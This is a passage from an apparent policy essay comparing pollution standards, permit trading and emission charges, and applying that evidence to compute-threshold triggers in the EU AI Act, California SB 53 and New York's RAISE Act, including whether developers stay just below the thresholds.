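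Plants may also pollute more when the surrounding water is monitored less. Chakraborti, in *Effects of Water Quality Monitoring on Plant-Level Pollution*, examined 264 large municipal plants in Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Virginia between 1990 and 2010, when monitoring of the surrounding water dropped by 70% in some places. Plants affected by the drop increased their discharges of oxygen-demanding waste by 18% to 39% relative to the others. These are public sewage works, so a profit-seeking firm might respond more or less strongly. Still, the finding fits Horowitz's view that plants respond to the community as well as to the permit, since river samples let people outside the plant notice a change.

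In the earlier model, the chance of being caught affected only a developer's decision about whether to comply. Evidence from paper mills suggests that it also affects firms that already comply, if their results are partly random. Stricter enforcement of an AI pass mark might therefore make developers that already pass more careful too. That is an inference from another industry, and it may be weaker for AI because a developer can often repeat a test before release, while a mill can't undo a month of high pollution.

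Horowitz warns that putting a price on water pollution by making permits tradable could substantially increase it, because plants would no longer need a safety margin. If ten plants each have a limit of 100 units and release 50 on average to be safe, together they release 500. With trading, a plant that went over its limit could buy permits from one that stayed under, so the ten plants could release 1,000 units, the full amount their permits allow. The regulator could prevent the increase by issuing permits for only 500 units, but it would have to know that plants had been releasing less than their limits allowed.

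### Which instrument should produce more innovation?

The water permit studies mostly cover how hard firms try with existing methods. Economists have also long argued about which instrument gives firms more reason to develop or adopt better ones. In the earlier example, cheaper safety methods saved a developer more under a charge than under a pass mark. Milliman and Prince (1989), in *Firm Incentives to Promote Technological Change in Pollution Control*, similarly compared five instruments and ranked emission taxes and auctioned permits highest. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, notes that models of this type all predict more innovation from market-based policies than from direct controls.

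Requate and Unold (2003), in *Environmental Policy Incentives to Adopt Advanced Abatement Technology*, dispute the ranking because permit prices change as firms adopt a new technology. Suppose a device costs $80,000 a year and removes 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year. If permits cost $100 a tonne, the first plants to install the device each gain $20,000 a year. As more plants install it, they need fewer permits and the price falls. Once the price reaches $80, the next plant gains nothing by installing the device instead of buying permits. A tax fixed at $100 a tonne would give every plant the same $20,000 gain, however many had already installed the device.

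A standard can also give stronger incentives than permits in this model. If every plant must remove the 1,000 tonnes and the old method costs $120,000, the device saves each plant $40,000, however many others install it. Requate and Unold conclude that taxes can give stronger incentives than permits, that standards may do so too, and that it makes no difference whether the government auctions permits or gives them away.

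The legal scholar David Driesen objects to the comparison itself, as Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) explain in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*. He points out that most traditional environmental rules already leave the choice of method to the firm. He also argues that trading probably weakens the overall incentive to innovate, because for every plant it rewards for doing more than the standard, it allows another to do less. If removing one more tonne would cost a plant $400, a standard gives the firm a reason to adopt any new method that costs less than $400. If the firm can buy a permit for $100 instead, it has a reason to adopt only methods that cost less than $100.

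Driesen is right about that plant, but unlike a fixed limit, trading also gives a plant with low costs a reason to improve beyond the standard. We can't tell from theory which effect is larger without knowing how many plants of each kind there are and what they could plausibly invent.

### Power-plant scrubbers before and after 1990

The best-known test of these arguments comes from scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power plants. Sulphur dioxide irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. New American plants first faced a national emission standard in 1971. A later rule required most coal-burning plants built after September 1978 to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide, or 70% if their emissions were already low. In 1990 Congress repealed the 90% rule and created a market in sulphur permits, which opened in 1995 for the dirtiest plants and in 2000 for most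 others.

Popp compared 180 scrubbers that came into use between 1973 and 1997. His counts show how many of them went beyond 90%:

| Rule that applied to the plant | Scrubbers | Removed exactly 90% | Removed more than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these federal rules (older plants) | 33 | 2 (6%) | 11 (33%) |
| 1971 emission standard | 80 | 23 (29%) | 13 (16%) |
| 90% removal rule | 41 | 18 (44%) | 7 (17%) |
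| 1990 Act | 26 | 3 (12%) | 22 (85%) |

Under the 90% rule, 18 of the 41 scrubbers removed exactly 90%. Economists call this bunching, an unusual cluster of firms or products just on the favourable side of a threshold. Carmakers have done the same around fuel-economy thresholds. Another 16 scrubbers removed less than 90%, 14 of them at plants that only had to remove 70%. After 1990, by contrast, 19 of 26 scrubbers removed at least 95%.

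Trading may not explain all of this contrast. Under the 90% rule, most new coal plants had to install a scrubber whether or not it suited them. After 1990 a plant could switch to low-sulphur coal instead, so the plants that still chose scrubbers were probably those that could use them best. The 1990 Act also gave extra permits to plants that installed equipment removing at least 90%, which created another threshold at 90%. A third of the scrubbers at older plants removed more than 90% even though none of these federal rules applied to them, perhaps partly because of state rules.

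Popp also examined what inventors had worked on. He counted patents related to sulphur dioxide control, giving less weight to old patents and to those too new to have spread, and estimated how the stock of patents affected scrubbers' performance and running costs. A patent from before 1990 had almost no effect on the share of pollution removed. An average patent from the 1990s raised that share by 0.024 percentage points after four years. Inventors received about 66 such patents a year, so one year's patents together raised removal by about 1.6 percentage points.

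Inventors also improved scrubbers under the older rules. An average patent from before 1990 cut a scrubber's running costs, which averaged about $3 million a year, by about $4,100 a year after four years. Popp calculates that over the life of the equipment, such a patent saved the 174 plants in his cost sample about $6 million in total, while an average American patent took about $1.5 million of research. As the earlier model predicts for a pass mark, these improvements lowered the cost of compliance without making the air cleaner.

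Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, looking at the same history, agree that regulation drove invention but credit the older standards with most of it. Inventors filed at most four relevant patents a year before 1970, when Congress created national air-quality standards, and at least 76 a year from then on. The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s. By 1989, before Congress had created the sulphur market, the best scrubbers could remove 95% of sulphur dioxide. The cost of building a scrubber fell by half over about twenty years. Running costs also fell with experience, to 83% of their previous level each time American plants doubled the total amount of power they had generated with scrubbers.

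Public research money alone achieved much less. The federal government had supported research on sulphur control since 1955, long before patenting took off. In Taylor and colleagues' statistical analysis, new and expected laws account for 64% of the variation in a narrowly defined set of patents and 39% in a broader set, while public research spending accounts for 4% in the broader set. These are correlations in a single industry, but the timing also suggests that expected laws encouraged patenting. Patenting peaked in 1988, after an attempt to tighten the law failed in 1987, and the experts they interviewed thought that inventors had been preparing for new rules.

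Permit trading was also less favourable to some technologies than earlier rules. Companies had been developing cheaper scrubbers that removed a moderate share of the sulphur, expecting Congress to require them at all plants. After 1990, electricity companies found it cheaper to burn low-sulphur coal at many plants and install a few very effective scrubbers elsewhere, so the market for the moderately effective scrubbers disappeared.

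The two studies can be read as consistent, with the standards creating the technology and the price leading plants to make fuller use of it. Scrubbers that removed 95% of sulfur dioxide existed by 1989, but few plants under the 90% rule bought one that exceeded the requirement. Once each extra tonne removed saved a permit, plants had a reason to use the more effective scrubbers.

The two studies conflict over whether inventions made before 1990 improved sulfur dioxide removal. Taylor and colleagues show removal rising steadily before 1990, while Popp finds that patents from that period contributed nothing to it. Popp measured the equipment that plants installed, so a patent that made 95% removal possible would not have affected his results while plants were buying equipment that removed 90%. He anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis assuming that patents take 17 years to have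 their full effect, with the same result. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because his post-1990 stock of patents grew in the same years that plants were adapting to the new law.

Neither study can fully separate the effect of the type of rule from the effect of its strictness. The sulphur cap was not especially hard to meet. Forecasters had expected permits to cost $250 to $350 a tonne in the first phase, but the price soon fell towards $100, partly because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to ship. With cheap permits and cheap coal, electricity companies had less reason to pay for new technology, and the total number of patents fell, though a stricter cap might have led to more of them.

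Congress created the sulphur market mainly to cut emissions at a lower cost, rather than to encourage innovation. Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments*, judge the programme "a great success by almost all measures". Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) reports that trading cost less than a conventional rule would have, but that the savings were smaller than expected, in part because some plants bought expensive scrubbers when cheaper measures would have been enough.

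Taylor and colleagues would prefer strict standards that regulators revisit about every five years and tighten as technology improves. Japan's Top Runner scheme for appliances works on a similar principle. A regular schedule might give firms a continuing reason to innovate. But if a firm's own progress leads regulators to tighten the standard, the firm still has a reason to hide that progress, as in the earlier model.

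### Lead, nitrogen oxides and carbon

The sulphur market replaced an older rule while fuel prices and technology were changing. Studies of other pricing schemes use different comparisons, each with its own gaps.

Under the tradable performance standard described earlier, American refineries could trade credits for lead in petrol between 1982 and 1987. Kerr and Newell (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, studied when refineries installed isomerisation units, which raise the octane of petrol without lead. Stricter limits increased adoption. With trading, refineries that could cut lead cheaply became more likely to install the units, relative to refineries with high costs, than they had been under uniform limits.

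The findings support both sides of the argument about trading. Low-cost refineries had a reason to exceed the standard, while high-cost refineries could buy credits and put off the investment. The country got the lead reduction from the plants that could provide it most cheaply. But the study follows one existing technology, so it shows adoption rather than invention. Trading also lasted only a few years, while the overall limit was falling sharply, so it is hard to say what it would have done under a constant limit.

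**Nitrogen oxides in Sweden.** In 1992 Sweden began charging the operators of large boilers 40 kronor for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emitted. These gases contribute to smog and acid rain. Sweden returned almost all of the money to the same operators in proportion to the energy they produced. *Refunded Emission Payments Theory, Distribution of Costs, and Swedish Experience of NOx Abatement* (Sterner and Höglund Isaksson, 2006) analyses the scheme.

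Suppose two plants produce the same amount of energy, but one emits 20 tonnes and the other 40. The cleaner plant pays 800,000 kronor and the dirtier one pays 1.6 million. The government returns the 2.4 million in equal parts, so the cleaner plant ends up 400,000 kronor ahead and the dirtier one 400,000 behind. The industry as a whole pays only for cleaner equipment and the cost of running the scheme. Returning the money therefore deals with one drawback of the charge in the earlier model, where it could stop a developer from launching at all.

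A refund slightly weakens the incentive to cut emissions. If the dirtier plant cuts one tonne, it saves 40,000 kronor in charges, but the shared pot also shrinks by 40,000, which reduces the plant's own refund by 20,000. When hundreds of plants share the pot, as in Sweden, a typical plant loses very little of its refund by cutting a tonne.

Emissions per unit of energy at the Swedish plants fell by roughly 40% during the 1990s. The charge was high enough to matter, and plants could gain from every further kilogram they removed. But this is a trend over time, and some plants also had emission limits to meet, so the charge may not explain the whole fall. Some of the improvement may also have come from the scheme's requirement to measure emissions continuously, which helped operators find cheap adjustments they had previously missed.

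**Carbon in Europe.** Since 2005, the EU Emissions Trading System has required power stations and large factories to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. Governments initially gave most permits away, and they gave away too many. The first full set of measured emissions, published in spring 2006, showed that firms had emitted less in 2005 than their permits allowed. The permit price fell by about half within days, from around €30 a tonne. Firms couldn't save these early permits for use after 2007, so the permits were almost worthless by the end of that year.

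When permits cost nothing, a firm has no reason to cut another tonne of emissions. For that period the scheme, although it was a market, worked like a standard that almost every firm had already met. Governments had set the total number of permits too high, partly because they did not yet have reliable figures for what firms emitted.

The scheme still appears to have affected research. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, compared firms in the scheme with similar firms outside it, often excluded because their sites were too small. They estimate that regulated firms increased their low-carbon patenting by as much as 10%, and found no sign that they patented less in other areas. Since the scheme covered only a small share of the firms that patent low-carbon technology, this raised Europe's total low-carbon patenting by only about 1%.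 Firms may have been responding to expected future prices as well as current ones. Matching similar firms can also miss differences between the two groups, and a patent doesn't by itself reduce emissions.

*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers in the EU's emissions trading scheme with similar ones outside it. It found that the regulated firms cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 14% to 16%, with no detectable fall in economic activity. This is better evidence that the price caused the reduction than a before-and-after comparison could provide. However, the study covers manufacturers in one country, not the power stations that accounted for much of Europe's emissions. It also didn't compare the carbon price with a strict emission standard, so it can't show whether a standard would have done as well.

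### What made these prices workable

In each of these schemes, the government could measure what it was pricing. American power plants in the sulphur market had to run monitors in their chimneys. Refineries knew how much lead they added to petrol, and a factory can calculate most of its carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. Sweden first charged only large boilers because continuous monitors were too expensive for small ones, then extended the charge to smaller plants later in the decade. Continuous monitoring is harder to cheat on than occasional testing, which some carmakers passed by building vehicles that ran cleanly only in the laboratory.

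Emissions were also frequent. A power plant produces some pollution every hour it runs, so good and bad hours largely cancel out over a year, and the annual total is a good indication of how the plant is managed. An operator who adjusts a boiler can see the effect on the bill within weeks. Good and bad hours cancel out less over shorter periods. Horowitz predicts that enforcing daily limits would lead water plants to discharge less, because they would need a bigger safety margin, while annual limits would lead them to discharge more.

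Most of the schemes covered many sources. The second phase of the sulphur market included more than 2,000 plants, enough that buyers could find sellers and no single accident would determine total emissions. Refunds also work better in a large group. If five equal firms shared the revenue from the Swedish charge, a firm that cut its emissions would lose a fifth of what it saved on the charge, because its refund would shrink. Each firm would also have a strong interest in how its four rivals behaved.

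Trading also depends on a tonne of pollution doing roughly the same harm wherever it is emitted. A plant that buys permits may keep polluting its neighbours while the air improves elsewhere. Legal Planet finds limited evidence of such problems in American air-pollution markets. Firms in RECLAIM, a much-criticised programme in Southern California, cut their emissions by 20% compared with firms outside it. All groups of residents got cleaner air, but Black residents gained more than white residents and Hispanic residents gained less.

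The EU's experience shows that even for an easily measured pollutant, the cap needs to be below what firms would have emitted anyway. Governments there initially set the cap too high, but they could correct it in the next phase because a year of emissions data showed how far off they had been. A regulator of frontier AI would have only a handful of leading developers to compare, and no such yearly total for a rare catastrophe.

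## Do compute triggers lead developers to stay below them?

Unlike the risk of a catastrophe, training compute is easy to count, and a developer can count it before the model has harmed anyone. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have attached legal duties to that count. But the developer chooses how much compute to use, so a company that dislikes the duties can avoid them by training a smaller model. In other industries, firms facing similar thresholds have often stayed just on the favourable side. Theory suggests that a few AI developers would do the same, but so far there is no clear evidence that any has.

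### The lines and what they switch on

The EU has the lower threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and classes such a model as posing systemic risk. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against theft and attack.

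This threshold is flexible. Article 52, in the European Commission's text, lets a developer above it argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Under Annex XIII, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the Commission must weigh compute alongside factors such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the quality or size of the training data. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't require passing the Act again.

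California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. In California, every developer of a model above the compute threshold has some duties, but only those also above the revenue threshold have all of them.

| Law | Compute line | Second test | Main duties | Maximum fine |
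|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None, though the Commission can designate models below the line | Notify, evaluate, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | All: publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents. Large developers: also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
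| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The fines differ far more than the thresholds do. The EU maximum, set by Article 101 in the European Commission's text, rises with a company's turnover. A developer with €20 billion in turnover risks up to €600 million, and one with €1 billion risks up to €30 million. If the duties cost €20 million, the larger developer has reason to comply even if it expects only a 4% chance of the maximum fine, while the smaller one would need to expect a chance of about 67%. A Californian fine of $1 million would matter little to either. But the Californian duties are mostly to publish and report, which is cheaper, and a company caught lying about safety has more to lose than the fine.

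European enforcement is also very new. According to EUbusiness's *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties began on 2 August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Any reaction to the EU's compute threshold so far has therefore been mostly to the prospect of enforcement.

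### Who gains by training a smaller model?

Suppose, using invented dollar figures, that extra duties cost a developer $20 million only if its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and that each cut of 0.1 × 10^25 FLOP makes the model worth $5 million less to the developer. The developer then compares the value it would lose by staying just below the threshold with the $20 million it would save.

| Planned training run (× 10^25 FLOP) | Value lost by stopping just under the line ($ million) | Duties avoided ($ million) | Net gain from stopping ($ million) |
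|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 1.3 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 20 | −5 |
| 4.0 | 150 | 20 | −130 |

Developers planning runs between 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP do better to stay just below the 10^25 threshold, while those planning larger runs cross it and comply with the rules. If everyone behaved this way, models would cluster just under 10^25 FLOP, with none between there and 1.4 × 10^25 and the usual spread above that.

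The affected band is narrow compared with the growth of training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which is not the EU study of the same title, reports that training runs have grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer goes from 1.0 to 1.4 in about three months. A developer that plans a run of 1.3 this year and stops at the line saves $5 million. Next year it would want a run of 5.2, and staying under the line would cost it $210 million if each cut still cost the same. So for a company keeping pace with the leaders, stopping under the line at best puts off the duties for one model. It makes more sense for a company that never intended to go far beyond the line.

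A developer with one model above the line has already hired evaluators and written procedures, so a second might cost it only another $5 million in duties, and it would shrink only a run planned at less than 1.1. Similarly, a developer that thinks there is an even chance the Commission will designate its model anyway saves only $10 million on average by stopping short, so it would shrink only a run planned at less than 1.2. The prospect of designation discourages stopping short only if the Commission is ready to use the power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reports from an internal document that the Commission has given the rules on designation criteria a lower priority for the year.

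According to Recital 112, on Mishcon de Reya's site, training a large model takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. They can therefore know beforehand whether a model will be above or below a compute threshold, and choose deliberately. That choice is harder for a paper mill facing a pollution limit, because the bacteria that treat its waste respond to the weather.

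A revenue threshold can also create a notch. Suppose the full Californian duties, which apply above $500 million in revenue, cost $20 million a year, and a developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. A developer expecting $550 million in revenue would make $10 million on the last $50 million, less than the duties cost, so it would make more profit by turning those customers away. The same is true of any developer expecting between $500 million and $600 million. I doubt many managers would turn customers away, since investors in AI companies pay for growth. The more serious weakness of a revenue test is that a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell can train a very large model and still avoid the full duties.

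A charge of $2 million for every 0.1 × 10^25 FLOP comes to the same $20 million for a run exactly at the line, but the amount owed doesn't jump there. A developer pays $10 million for a run of 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP and $80 million for a run of 4.0 × 10^25. Stopping at 0.99 instead of 1.01 saves $400,000 rather than $20 million, so developers have no reason to cluster just below the line. However, every developer has a small reason to economise on compute, including those with harmless models. Nobody in the example would cut compute, because each step is worth $5 million to the developer and adds only $2 million in charges, but a developer would cut any compute that was worth less to it than the charge. Like the line, the charge gives a developer no financial reward for making a model of a given size safer.

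### Carmakers and French employers

Good evidence from outside AI supports the prediction that firms gather on the favourable side of a notch. The American "gas guzzler" tax on cars with poor fuel economy rises in steps from $1,000 to $7,700 a car. A manufacturer pays $1,000 on a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing on one rated at 22.5. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found more cars just on the better side of such steps than a smooth distribution would produce. Carmakers had evidently adjusted their designs by tiny amounts to get there. A car at 22.4 needs an improvement of less than half a per cent to save its maker $1,000, while a car at 22.0 needs more than 2% for the same saving.

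Japan set easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, again in steps, so a carmaker could meet its target by making a car heavier. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimate that about 10% of Japanese vehicles gained weight because of the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms. The rule was meant to reduce fuel use, but it gave carmakers a reason to build cars that burned more fuel and did more damage in a crash. The regulator used weight only to sort cars into classes, as AI rules use compute to sort models, and carmakers added weight because that was cheaper than improving fuel economy.

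In France, many labour rules begin when a firm reaches 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimate that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the cost to the economy at 3.4% of GDP in their main case and 1.3% if wages could fall freely, because productive firms stayed small and labour was poorly allocated. Those totals depend heavily on the model. Later French research by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues suggests that much of the clustering came from firms under-reporting their staff rather than declining to hire.

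These are good reasons to expect some response to a compute threshold, but weaker grounds for predicting how large it would be. Japanese carmakers make many models and can add a few kilograms to each, and France has thousands of firms that might employ either 49 or 51 people. A frontier developer trains only a few large models a year, and its planned training compute changes by multiples rather than by a per cent or two.

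### Nvidia's export chips

The closest AI example is the United States' October 2022 restriction on exporting to China the processors used to train large models. It covered chips that met thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. The speed threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the speed of the A100, a chip sold by Nvidia, the leading maker. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a slower-connection version of its next chip, the H100, for China and called it the H800.

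A chip was restricted only if it exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia could reduce whichever property mattered less to its customers. The slower connection is a manageable handicap when thousands of chips work on one model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which competed with leading American models when it was released in December 2024.

In October 2023 the US government changed the limits. It dropped the test of connection speed and instead used total processing power and processing power relative to the chip's area. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits, so Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with much less processing power. That December Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit, she would put export controls on the new chip the next day.

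Her threat weakens the incentive to redesign a chip, because redesign is expensive and the seller recovers the cost only if the threshold stays unchanged for long enough. Nvidia had roughly a year of sales before the first revision of the rule, which was apparently enough to recover the cost. Designation under the EU AI Act could deter model developers in the same way if they expect the Commission to act quickly.

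The Nvidia case shows that an AI company will design a product to fit a regulatory threshold when a lot of money depends on it, but the consequences of exceeding that threshold were much larger than under any of the laws on training compute. Nvidia stood to lose most of its Chinese market for those chips, whereas a model developer that exceeds a compute threshold can still sell its model after completing the required paperwork and tests and putting safeguards in place.

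### Have model developers done the same?

Many developers have trained models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs, had counted more than 30 such models from about a dozen developers by June 2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. Meta said it had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, just before the Act entered into force. These figures don't suggest that developers generally stay below the threshold, but the notch example doesn't predict that they would. In that example, only developers planning to use slightly more than 10^25 FLOP should stop short, and those planning to use 3 or 4 × 10^25 should ignore the threshold.

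To find those developers, a researcher would need to know training compute quite accurately, and most companies don't publish it. Erben and colleagues note that among the developers of recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training. Outsiders estimate the rest. The standard rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × words or word-pieces read in training

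For DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion word-pieces, this gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's line. Estimates are much rougher when the information is less complete, and Epoch considers even its more confident ones accurate only to within about a factor of three. A model estimated at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP might have used 0.4 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25.

There are also too few models to tell whether developers stay below the threshold. Suppose outsiders knew of 60, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.3 and 30 × 10^25 FLOP. Only about four would fall between 1.0 and 1.4 × 10^25. If developers had shrunk all four to get under the threshold, there would be slightly more models just below it and a small gap just above it, which could easily happen by chance. Research on carmakers and French firms had far more observations and better measurements.

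So the absence of visible bunching is weak evidence on whether developers are staying below the thresholds deliberately. A developer may also train a small model for reasons unrelated to a threshold. DeepSeek had a limited supply of chips, partly because of the export rules, and its V3 model is too far below the EU's threshold to look like an attempt to stay just under it.

GPT-5 is a more interesting case because OpenAI had no such shortage. Epoch estimated in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5 (But GPT-6 Probably Won't)* (2025) that OpenAI had used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation is technical, although a suspicious reader might think OpenAI was trying to stay below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found that enlarging the first stage of training would bring smaller and slower gains than putting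 extra work into the later stages for a smaller model, which train it to reason through problems.

The dates favour Epoch's explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after a federal order requiring developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP was revoked in January and before California's governor signed SB 53 in September. OpenAI might have anticipated the law, since California had debated a similar threshold the year before, but complying would have cost little for a company of its size. On Epoch's estimates, both models were also above the EU's threshold, so a smaller run didn't reduce OpenAI's duties there.

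The same technical change makes this question harder to study. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved by using more compute while answering a question, and how other developers quickly followed. The smaller o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly trained with less compute than the 10^26 threshold California had proposed that year. If developers now train models with less compute than the same abilities once required, regulation could be the reason, but developers also had strong commercial reasons to make that change.

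Developers can sometimes shift or split compute so that less of it counts towards the threshold, which wouldn't show up in the size of training runs. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of what counts gives developers a reason to choose designs that comply technically but defeat its purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise expect developers to have an incentive to keep models just below a threshold. Both are predictions, and neither paper reports a developer doing so. The Commission has already closed one gap by counting a large model's compute towards a compact version of it, as Technology's Legal Edge reports in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

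### Asking for a higher line

Companies can also avoid the duties by persuading the regulator to raise the threshold, and there is direct evidence of such lobbying. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for the EU's threshold to rise to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. It argued that the existing threshold covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended.

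People without an affected company's stake in the threshold agree. Erben and colleagues also recommended 10^26, arguing that the current threshold would capture too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. They prefer a threshold that captures only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for the regulator to examine properly. Bertuzzi reports that EU governments have also pressed for an update and that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to one. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, goes further and criticises the use of a single number as a break with the EU's principle of technology-neutral regulation.

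The submission also argues that the threshold could discourage safety improvements. A draft of the Commission's guidelines would have added the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to build it, so a company with a model just under the threshold might avoid a small safety improvement for fear of crossing it. The logic is sound, and this would be an unusually bad outcome because lawmakers want such improvements. How many models it could affect depends on how much compute the modifications use. Heim and Koessler say that later adjustments usually take around 1% of the compute used in the main training run, so a typical round matters only to a model within about 1% of the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite a newer case, DeepSeek's R1, in which this kind of work took about 20% of the compute. If safety training grew to that share of the total, a model could reach the threshold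 after a main run of only 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The final guidelines eased the problem for other companies that adapt a model. These companies now count as the model's provider only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The original developer's later training can still count toward the total. A regulator could remove the incentive to limit safety training by leaving it out of the total, but developers would then have a reason to label more of their training as safety training.

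Erben and colleagues suggest that the line could instead move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would stop the law from covering more and more old models. But it would also make the line easier for some developers to stay below, which they don't discuss. Under a fixed line, a developer whose runs grow fourfold a year would soon have to give up too much growth to stay below it. If the line also grows fourfold a year, a company somewhat behind the leaders can stay just under it for years without giving up any growth. The leader can't do this, because the line is set at a tenth of its own largest run.

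### A cheap filter, or a rule for the whole company

Heim and Koessler defend compute triggers as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They would then use evaluations of what a model can do to decide which safeguards it needs. They accept that compute is a crude measure of a model's abilities and an even cruder measure of its risk. However, a developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with cost, so small companies stay out of scope. No other measure they consider has all of these advantages. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, takes a similar position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025).

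Using the threshold only as a filter also shrinks the notch. If crossing it cost $1 million for a notification and some basic tests, only developers planning runs below 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example would gain by staying under it. The expensive safeguards would depend on the evaluation, so a developer couldn't avoid them by cutting its compute by 2%. Crossing the EU's threshold triggers duties to reduce risk and secure the model as well as to notify, although the rebuttal route offers developers of harmless models a way to avoid them.

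They also argue that stopping short of the threshold probably makes a model less dangerous, because with a given design and training method, a model trained on less compute is less capable. An AI developer that cuts its compute may therefore be doing roughly what the regulator would like, unlike a Japanese carmaker that makes matters worse by adding weight to a car. I think this holds only for large cuts. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would. The difference between 1.3 and 1.0 is slight by comparison, and a developer could make it up with such techniques without going near the threshold.

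Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model. As an illustration, they describe a law that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year or plans to this year. A covered company would have duties for its activities as a whole, which might include how it vets staff, protects its secrets and uses its own models internally. These activities matter for safety, but a rule about one model's training run doesn't cover them.

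An entity-based trigger removes the reason to shrink a particular model. A developer that spends $3 billion a year stays covered whether its next run uses 0.99 or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and could escape only by cutting its research by two-thirds. The trigger also spares the regulator some arguments about measurement, such as whether to count a failed run that a developer has to restart. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that a company might spread its spending over several legal entities. But they point out that courts already see through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

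A $1 billion threshold on research spending still leaves a notch, but in a different place. Suppose the duties cost $20 million and each dollar of research returns $1.20. Cutting $100 million of research then costs a developer $20 million in profit, so developers planning to spend between $1 billion and $1.1 billion would do better to stay under the threshold. What they would cut depends on which research counts. The sample wording covers "any activity intended to develop or train" advanced models, which could include much of the work of making them safe. If so, dropping a safety project would reduce a developer's counted spending as much as dropping any other project of the same size, and the safety project probably earns it less. Lawmakers could exempt safety research, but regulators would then have to police what qualifies.

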